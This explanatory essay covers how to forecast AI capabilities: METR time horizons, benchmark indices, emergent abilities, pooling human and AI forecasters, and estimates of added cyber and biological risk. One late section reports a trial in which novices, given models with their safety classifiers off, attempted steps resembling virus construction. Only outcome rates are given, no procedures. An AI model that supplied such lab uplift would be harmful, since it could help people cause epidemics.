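In February METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval is barely above Opus 4.5's horizon, and the top is far above Cotra's 80th percentile for December, so the estimate alone could not show whether progress had sped up. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

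Cotra changed her mind mainly because of the results on individual tasks. Nineteen of the test's tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, and ten more months of AI progress were still to come. In March she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from 12 hours, horizons would have to double about every three and a half months.

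### METR's latest figures

In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the next round of measurements on 20 November, after METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

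If a working week means 40 hours, Astra has reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her March guess now looks somewhat high, because going from 40 to 100 hours would take nearly five months at the reported rate. Both comparisons are inexact because METR has changed the tasks again.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the release of version 1.1, had already estimated that rate. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer expand that training so fast. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

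### What the horizon leaves out

A model with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a professional's daily work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people whose completion times set the task lengths are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reviewed nine existing benchmarks and found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but horizon lengths varied widely. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software. A forecaster can therefore cautiously apply the software trend's slope to another field, but must measure that field's starting level separately.

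The human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the recent acceleration is partly a measurement error. METR (2026) found in a March note that capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10–15%, which is small compared with the published intervals.

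*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises a more basic problem with using hours as the scale. The jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. But when the paper estimates ability from the pattern of successes and failures alone, the results match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The spacing between models therefore hardly depends on how long the tasks take people, but the conversion into hours does, and it becomes guesswork beyond the longest tasks people have completed.

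The measure also covers mostly work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November study, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design: newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Forecasters can't yet extrapolate a trend from grades like these.

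Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small. This criticism applies to forecasts about the whole economy, but less to forecasts about hacking or programming, the skills the tasks test. METR's January note defends a similarly limited claim, that the slope over several orders of magnitude is informative but the exact horizon of any one model is not. The note also warns against extrapolating far ahead. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

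### Pooling benchmarks into one index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many short series into one that outlasts any single test. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared on one scale if other models took both tests. The method does not assume how ability grows over time, so a forecaster can fit the trend afterwards. Ho and colleagues found that the method can detect a rapid acceleration.

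Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Thirteen months at that rate would add 15 points, giving a score of 165 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. This comparison tests whether the trend is linear, but it is not a true backtest, because the 14-point rate was estimated partly from models released during those months.

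The index also agrees with METR's series. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, mentions a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's rate since 2023. Some of this agreement is expected, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

An overall index averages many abilities, so it can rank models differently from the ability being forecast. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trails it on the software engineering version, 164 to 167. At 14 points a year, that three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. Someone forecasting cyberattacks should use an index of cyber tests if enough exist, and otherwise expect errors of at least this size.

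Indices are most useful for spotting a change of trend. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. But METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR thought most useful.

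Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. A boost from spending lasts only as long as budgets keep growing, but if AI help is the cause, progress could keep accelerating as models improve. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's rate. A doubling of the pace therefore belongs in the forecast range, but it is not yet the obvious central forecast for the whole industry.

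### Two-step forecasts of agents

Agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out a task with tools, often have results for too few models to fit a line. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a general measure, Elo ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two models' answers and exist for many more models. It extends the trend in ratings over time, then uses the relation between rating and benchmark score to predict the score.

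"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" backtested six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. Some methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training computation, while others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as its Elo rating. The paper then used the Elo-based method to forecast three agent benchmarks. It predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, and agents with simple scaffolding would reach 54%.

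The forecast of 87% was six points too high, about the same error as the AI Digest crowd's. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The test itself may have held scores down, since all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. A forecaster who fits a logit should check for a practical ceiling like this and use it instead of 100% as the upper limit.

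A two-step forecast makes sense when the intermediate measure has a long record and the target has a short one. It can fail if developers train specifically for the measure or the target, because that changes the relation between the two. Cyber agents are a likely example, since developers may limit or improve hacking skills while general ratings continue on their previous trend.

### Whether abilities appear abruptly

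All of these methods assume that progress is gradual on some scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt this. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. On several tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

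Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Most of the apparent cases in a large collection of tasks used measures that give no credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a stricter measure.

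The same arithmetic applies to a cyberattack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated network The Last Ones does, and one failure ends it:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so the figures are only illustrative. They show how, within one or two model generations, steady improvement can turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does. This could explain the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

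The jump is still dangerous after rescoring, because an attacker may gain nothing from completing 31 of 32 steps but control the network after completing the last one. If testers record partial progress, though, rescoring can help them anticipate the jump. However, it is much easier to find a smooth measure after an ability has appeared than to know beforehand which measure will matter.

Later work suggests that such jumps can be predicted in some cases, but not reliably. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the jump in performance then appeared at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Training computation grows four- to sixfold a year, so this would give at most a year's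 warning.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict task scores from smaller models and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern completely. Indices and time horizons have followed straighter lines than individual tasks, probably because they average over many tasks whose jumps come at different times. Someone forecasting a single task should therefore use a much wider range than the index's trend suggests, and should not treat a series of zero scores as evidence that success is far off.

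### Benchmark trends and work inside companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argued in November 2026 that benchmark trends mislead even about AI research, the field they are supposed to describe best. Google and OpenAI have published how often agents succeed at tasks that their own staff assign. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible instructions, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from capability indices are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

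OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two bands of task length. Treating each band as its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points gives a rough check on Naam's claim:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
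| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The check supports Naam on the level of the horizon, since it also gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes in October. The 80% horizon barely grew, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's series. The 80% figures are less reliable because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If unclear instructions or broken tools make some assignments fail however good the model is, those failures will lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

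The gap in level is fairly unsurprising. METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert at the company might finish the same task several times faster. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold gap, but not a 33-fold or 41-fold one. However, a constant gap of any size would only delay the trend. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months, after which performance on real work would reach the level that benchmarks show today. Naam's case for much slower progress therefore depends on the gap continuing to widen.

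The best reply is that the mix of tasks people assign changes. As models improve, staff hand over harder work, and OpenAI warns that such changes may have affected its figures. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If assignments were split evenly between these two types, the overall rate would be 52%. If the second type grew to 70% of assignments because staff had come to trust the agents more, the rate would fall to 41% with no change in any model. METR's tasks don't have this problem because they stay fixed between revisions.

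This shows that the company data could understate progress, but not by how much. The data could also overstate progress if staff learn which jobs suit an agent and stop assigning the rest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, so the success rates may be too high. A company could settle much of the dispute by keeping a fixed sample of real assignments and running every new model on it.

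Until one does, how much to discount a benchmark trend depends on the milestone. Automating a research department involves many tasks whose results are hard to judge, and Naam's figures give good reason to expect it later than the time-horizon chart implies. An attacker, by contrast, usually finds out quickly whether a step has worked and can try again. For the head of security, the 4.7-month doubling time measured in AISI's cyber series is therefore a better baseline than OpenAI's office data, with extra time added for the ways the company's network is harder than a test.

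## Collecting and combining judgements from people and AI forecasters

The head of security's trend forecast ends with a guess about how many months to add to account for the company's network being harder to attack than a test network. AISI's simulated networks have had no active defenders, so no series of results measures how much a security team slows a model down. Someone has to estimate that delay, and carelessly collected judgements can easily be worse than the trend line they are meant to improve.

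### When to depart from the baseline

Forecasters should adjust a baseline when they know something that past scores don't reflect. For example, a developer may have announced a model that no outsider has tested, or described a training method whose effect nobody has measured. Forecasters also need judgement for milestones that have no time series, such as taking over a defended network. Otherwise, they should usually keep the trend line, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it.

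People with a good reason to adjust a forecast can still adjust it too far, as the AI Digest respondents did on FrontierMath after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that its writer made the same mistake, having thought 75% a reasonable forecast for a score that ended at 40.7%. OpenAI had also reported a score of about 25% for o3, while the highest in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%. A forecaster should check whether the body that settles the question would have got the same score.

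Sometimes detailed rules give forecasters a reason to adjust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answer to LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. He gave 2% for 2027 because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts a solution only after it has been in print for two years. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one.

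OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, close to Hassabis's date, though he works at a different company. If the two-year rule applies, the 2027 question will still resolve "no", and people who did not expect AI to solve the problem so soon will score well on it.

### A procedure for a small panel

1. Choose people who know different things, and write down how their answers will be combined before anyone gives one.
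2. Send everyone the same question, test record and baseline, with the calculation behind the baseline. Mayland suspects that some LEAP panelists had never seen Hassabis's remark.
3. Ask for a probability if the question is yes or no, and for percentiles (say the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th) if it concerns a date or a score. Ask for reasons too, including a "pre-mortem", in which panelists imagine that their forecast failed and explain why, once for each direction.
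4. Show everyone the answers and reasons without names.
5. Ask again, and keep both sets of answers.
6. Combine the second set.

Steps 3 to 5 are a version of the Delphi method. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a large Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague.

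Discussion seems to improve forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points to a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. But a group can also converge on a vivid but wrong argument. If the answers move closer together without anyone offering a new fact or correcting a misreading, the first-round answers may be a better guide to the panel's uncertainty.

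### Five ways to combine five answers

Suppose the head of security asks a panel how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, a model will take over a hardened simulated network while a security team defends it. Two superforecasters say 1% and 10%, a professional penetration tester says 40%, an AI forecasting system gives 50%, and an employee of an AI company says 60%.

| Method | Combined probability |
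|---|---|
| Median | 40% |
| Mean | 32% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 20% |
| Mean, counting the tester and the AI system twice | 36% |
| Mean, counting the two superforecasters twice | 25% |

The same five answers give anything from 20% to 40%, depending on how they are combined. If the company would start an expensive programme at 30%, the choice of method determines whether the programme starts, so the panel's organiser should fix the method in advance.

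The mean forecast can't have a worse Brier score than the panelists' average score, though it can do worse than the best panelist. If the event happens, the five panelists' scores average 0.512 and the mean forecast scores 0.460. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.156 and 0.104. The gain is 0.052 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the panel's answers.

To average log-odds, the forecaster converts each answer with the logit formula from the trend forecast, takes the mean and converts back. This gives extreme answers much more influence. If the first superforecaster had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean and median would hardly have changed, but the log-odds result would have fallen from 20% to 14%. A single answer of zero would make the result zero, which is sensible if that person knows something decisive but a serious error if they have misread the question. Capping answers,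 for example at 1% and 99%, limits how far one person can move the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, found that among the makers of prize-winning forecasting bots, those who capped their predictions tended to score higher.

The median resists careless answers, but in a small panel it can depend heavily on who turned up. Without the company employee, this panel's median would fall from 40% to 25%. It is still a reasonable default for larger panels, and the median forecast clearly beat individuals in the 2022 tournament. With only five people I would report the median, the mean and all five answers. <br>

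For questions about dates or scores, Metaculus combines the panelists' distributions by averaging their probabilities at each date or score. Averaging their percentiles instead would usually give a narrower range and hide some of the disagreement.

Some forecasters then recalibrate the result with Platt scaling, which fits a line to past forecasts:

logit(new) = a + b × logit(old)

If b is above 1, the formula generally pushes forecasts away from 50%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. But it could easily make forecasts of AI milestones worse. Past panels often gave low probabilities to events that then happened, and a correction learned from elections and share prices would have pushed those probabilities even lower.

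### Whom to ask, and how much weight to give them

The best evidence for favouring domain experts is that they were less wrong than superforecasters about AI in the 2022 tournament. But the four AI outcomes in that tournament largely had one cause, and the experts' advantage has not lasted. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If the time horizon doubled every four months from METR's May result of 3.1 hours, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026, so both forecasts look too late, the superforecasters' slightly less so.

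A person's general outlook on AI is no better a basis for weighting their forecasts, since AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines early were about as accurate as those who expected them late.

The evidence therefore supports roughly equal weights for experts and superforecasters. If one group is much larger, the organiser can combine the answers within each group first, so that the larger group does not dominate the result. A long track record on AI capability questions would justify extra weight, but few people have one.

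Company staff may know when the next model is due and how it scored in internal tests. They may also gain from making it look powerful to investors or harmless to regulators. Asking them for facts that can be shared with the whole panel is therefore better than asking them for a probability. When the facts are confidential, the organiser can report the forecast with and without the employee's estimate. In the invented panel, leaving out the employee's estimate lowers the mean from 32% to 25%.

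### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

AI systems can now serve as some of the forecasters on a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model.

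By July 2026, AI systems had almost caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi, the leader, was 0.41, meaning that equally good forecasters would show a gap at least as large 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

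Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, unlike in their normal practice. Because the AI systems answer newer questions, the institute has to adjust for question difficulty to compare them with the humans, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how the humans compare, but its objection is sound.

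Its complaint about copying may matter more for capability forecasts. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecaster median, had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. The result therefore favours neither people nor AI. A newly written question about a defended network has no market price to copy, so success on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast it.

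Metaculus's spring 2026 contest avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, over the same months. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The score on a yes/no question that resolves "yes" is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

The team of the ten best bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a single question, that score would be equivalent to giving 59.3% where the professionals gave 60%. A year earlier the average was −20, equivalent to giving 49% where the professionals gave 60%. The professionals' lead in spring was not statistically significant (p = 0.247), although nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. I think these results show that the bot team was nearly as accurate as the professionals on questions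 that resolve within a few months.

AI forecasters are also fast and cheap. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of the writer's research in half an hour. But in the Metaculus contest, adding bots to a team helped little after the top two and made the team worse after about ten. This is probably partly because the bots share models. Nine of the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

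If each forecaster's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation ρ, averaging n forecasters leaves this fraction of the variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging the forecasts of ten bots whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 82% of a single bot's error variance, compared with 37% for ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. A panel organiser should therefore run a few systems built on different models and count their median as one panelist's forecast.

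### Why this skill may not carry over

A planner often needs a conditional forecast, such as the chance that a model takes over a defended network if developers pause training. Most tests of AI forecasters omit such questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one of the stronger systems, covers only unconditional yes/no questions and warns that other kinds of question need significant additional work. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them.

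Keeping linked probabilities consistent is likely to be difficult. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about share returns. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise and 81.7% to either, when the last figure should have been 78.3%. Someone could guarantee a profit by placing a set of bets against those numbers, known as a "Dutch book". Answers were less consistent when questions linked two shares or several days. The most consistent model made only tiny errors, so this is a reason to check an AI's answers rather than ignore them. A panel organiser can ask for P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) in separate sessions, then check whether the product of the first two equals the third.

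Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast, and developers pause 60% of the time if it is fast and 10% of the time if it is slow. A pause lowers the chance of the milestone from 80% to 60% if progress is fast, and from 20% to 10% if it is slow. The chance of the milestone is 46% given a pause and 30% given no pause. Pausing appears to make the milestone more likely, even though it lowers the chance in both cases, because developers mostly pause when progress is fast.

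Nobody can rerun history with one thing changed to check a causal forecast. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, get around this by using a strategy game. They copy a saved game, change one thing and play on. So far the causal questions are only a demonstration. The game has also been used to test long-range forecasts, and at the longest horizons about half of the outcomes for a civilisation's treasury fell below a model's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

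Metaculus's standard prompt tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This suits a contest in which 67% of yes/no questions resolved "no", but it is poor advice for forecasting AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten notes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Forecasters even underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. The best systems had matched that baseline by July.

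Telling an AI to adopt a fast-progress view doesn't fix this. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system just raises all its AI estimates without working out the implications. Giving it more news may not help either, since *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news improved accuracy in some subjects but reduced it in others, when models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or shifted the definition of a term.

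### Dates for human-level AI

Differing definitions cause much of the confusion over when AI will match people. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 as the date. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts a more general milestone, which is closer to LEAP's.

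| | LEAP's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI Futures: superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures: top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks |
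| Other conditions | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; most panelists agree that it exists | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Presumably the same |
| Forecast | If it happens before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

LEAP's 2050 date assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% in about 2057.

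Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in what the forecasters were asked and when, rather than from disagreement. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still think that law or accountancy will take many years longer. LEAP also requires that a product be on sale at a limited price and that a majority of the panel acknowledge it, while a model used only inside one company could meet AI Futures' definition. LEAP's experts answered in April and May, before METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic, which was the largest single influence on the November update.

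These differences can't explain the whole gap. AI Futures gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher standard of ability than LEAP's. LEAP's experts give about 20% for their milestone by 2039. For both to be right, selling the system, cutting its price and persuading the panel would have to take more than a decade. Most of the gap must be real disagreement about the pace of progress, unless LEAP's experts have since changed their minds.

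Forecasts are easier to compare when they use the same definition and are made at the same time. The blogger thezvi responded to the November update in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This is a real but small disagreement with AI Futures.

AI Futures' own dates have moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had just moved its forecasts later. By November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures imply. Several of its new calculations give 2027 or 2028, but most depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those sources would affect many of them at once.

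Combining the forecasts cannot fix these problems. The average of 2027 and 2050 is about 2038, which neither group proposed and which answers neither question. The organiser should first ask both groups both questions, and then ask what they disagree about, such as whether automating AI research would quickly lead to the automation of other office work.

If the disagreement remains, a planner can average the probabilities for each date instead of the dates themselves. A planner who gives AI Futures' view a weight of only one-fifth, and takes 50% as the middle of its range, would still assign at least a 10% chance to AI that beats top experts before 2028, which a plan built around 2038 would not account for.

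## Forecasting how much harm a capability would add

The head of security's panel estimated the chance that a model will take over a defended test network by the end of 2027. That is not the chance that someone takes over the company's own network. Attackers may prefer other targets or lack access to the model, and skilled ones may already be able to break in without it. To get from the milestone to the risk, the head of security needs a second forecast, of how likely the harm is if a model reaches the milestone and if none does:

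P(harm) = P(milestone) × P(harm if reached) + (1 − P(milestone)) × P(harm if not reached)

The part of the risk that the capability adds is:

added risk = P(milestone) × [P(harm if reached) − P(harm if not reached)]

Take some invented numbers. The company has a 4% chance of a serious network takeover in 2028 if no model has reached the milestone by then, and a 10% chance if one has. With the invented panel's mean of 32% for the milestone, the overall chance is 0.32 × 10% + 0.68 × 4% = 5.9%, and the capability accounts for 1.9 points of it. The table varies one input at a time:

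| Chance of the milestone | Chance of harm if reached | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 32% | 5% | 4.3% |
| 32% | 20% | 9.1% |

The panel's 20% and 40% came from combining the same five answers in different ways. Choosing one figure over the other changes the company's estimated risk by only 1.2 points, while uncertainty about the second forecast changes it by almost five points.

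The date still matters, because the extra risk lasts from the milestone until the company's protection is ready. At six extra points a year, a six-month gap adds about three points and a two-year gap adds about 12.

The second forecast is conditional, so it has the same weakness as the forecasts about pausing AI development. A milestone may be associated with higher risk partly because models tend to reach it when AI in general is advancing quickly.

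### The 2025 study of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put this kind of question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

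| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Almost nine-tenths of the forecast increase disappears if AI companies prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), leading models have closed weights, and companies that make DNA to order must screen customers and orders. The closed-weights condition is hard to meet because the best open models trail closed ones by only months. The 0.4% therefore applies to conditions rather different from those of 2026.

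The middle two rows are in a surprising order. An AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza is much closer to causing an epidemic than one that does well on a written test, yet the median expert thought it slightly less dangerous. This could be chance, because the medians are uncertain. Some experts may also have taken the test result as a sign of a generally stronger AI that could help skilled attackers as well as non-experts.

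The median participant expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another listed ability, answering long-form questions about biological threats.

These results alone would raise the formula's estimate of the annual risk to 1.5%. But a trial that summer tested whether models could actually help beginners complete laboratory work.

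### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced cannot replicate by itself.

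The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

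| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, whereas in the 2022 tournament domain experts made better AI forecasts than superforecasters. With so few people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant.

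The virologists' largest error was in predicting how novices would do without AI. They expected almost a third to succeed using only the internet. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. To learn from such errors, forecasters should score their predictions for the control group separately from their predictions of AI's effect.

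The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
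| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

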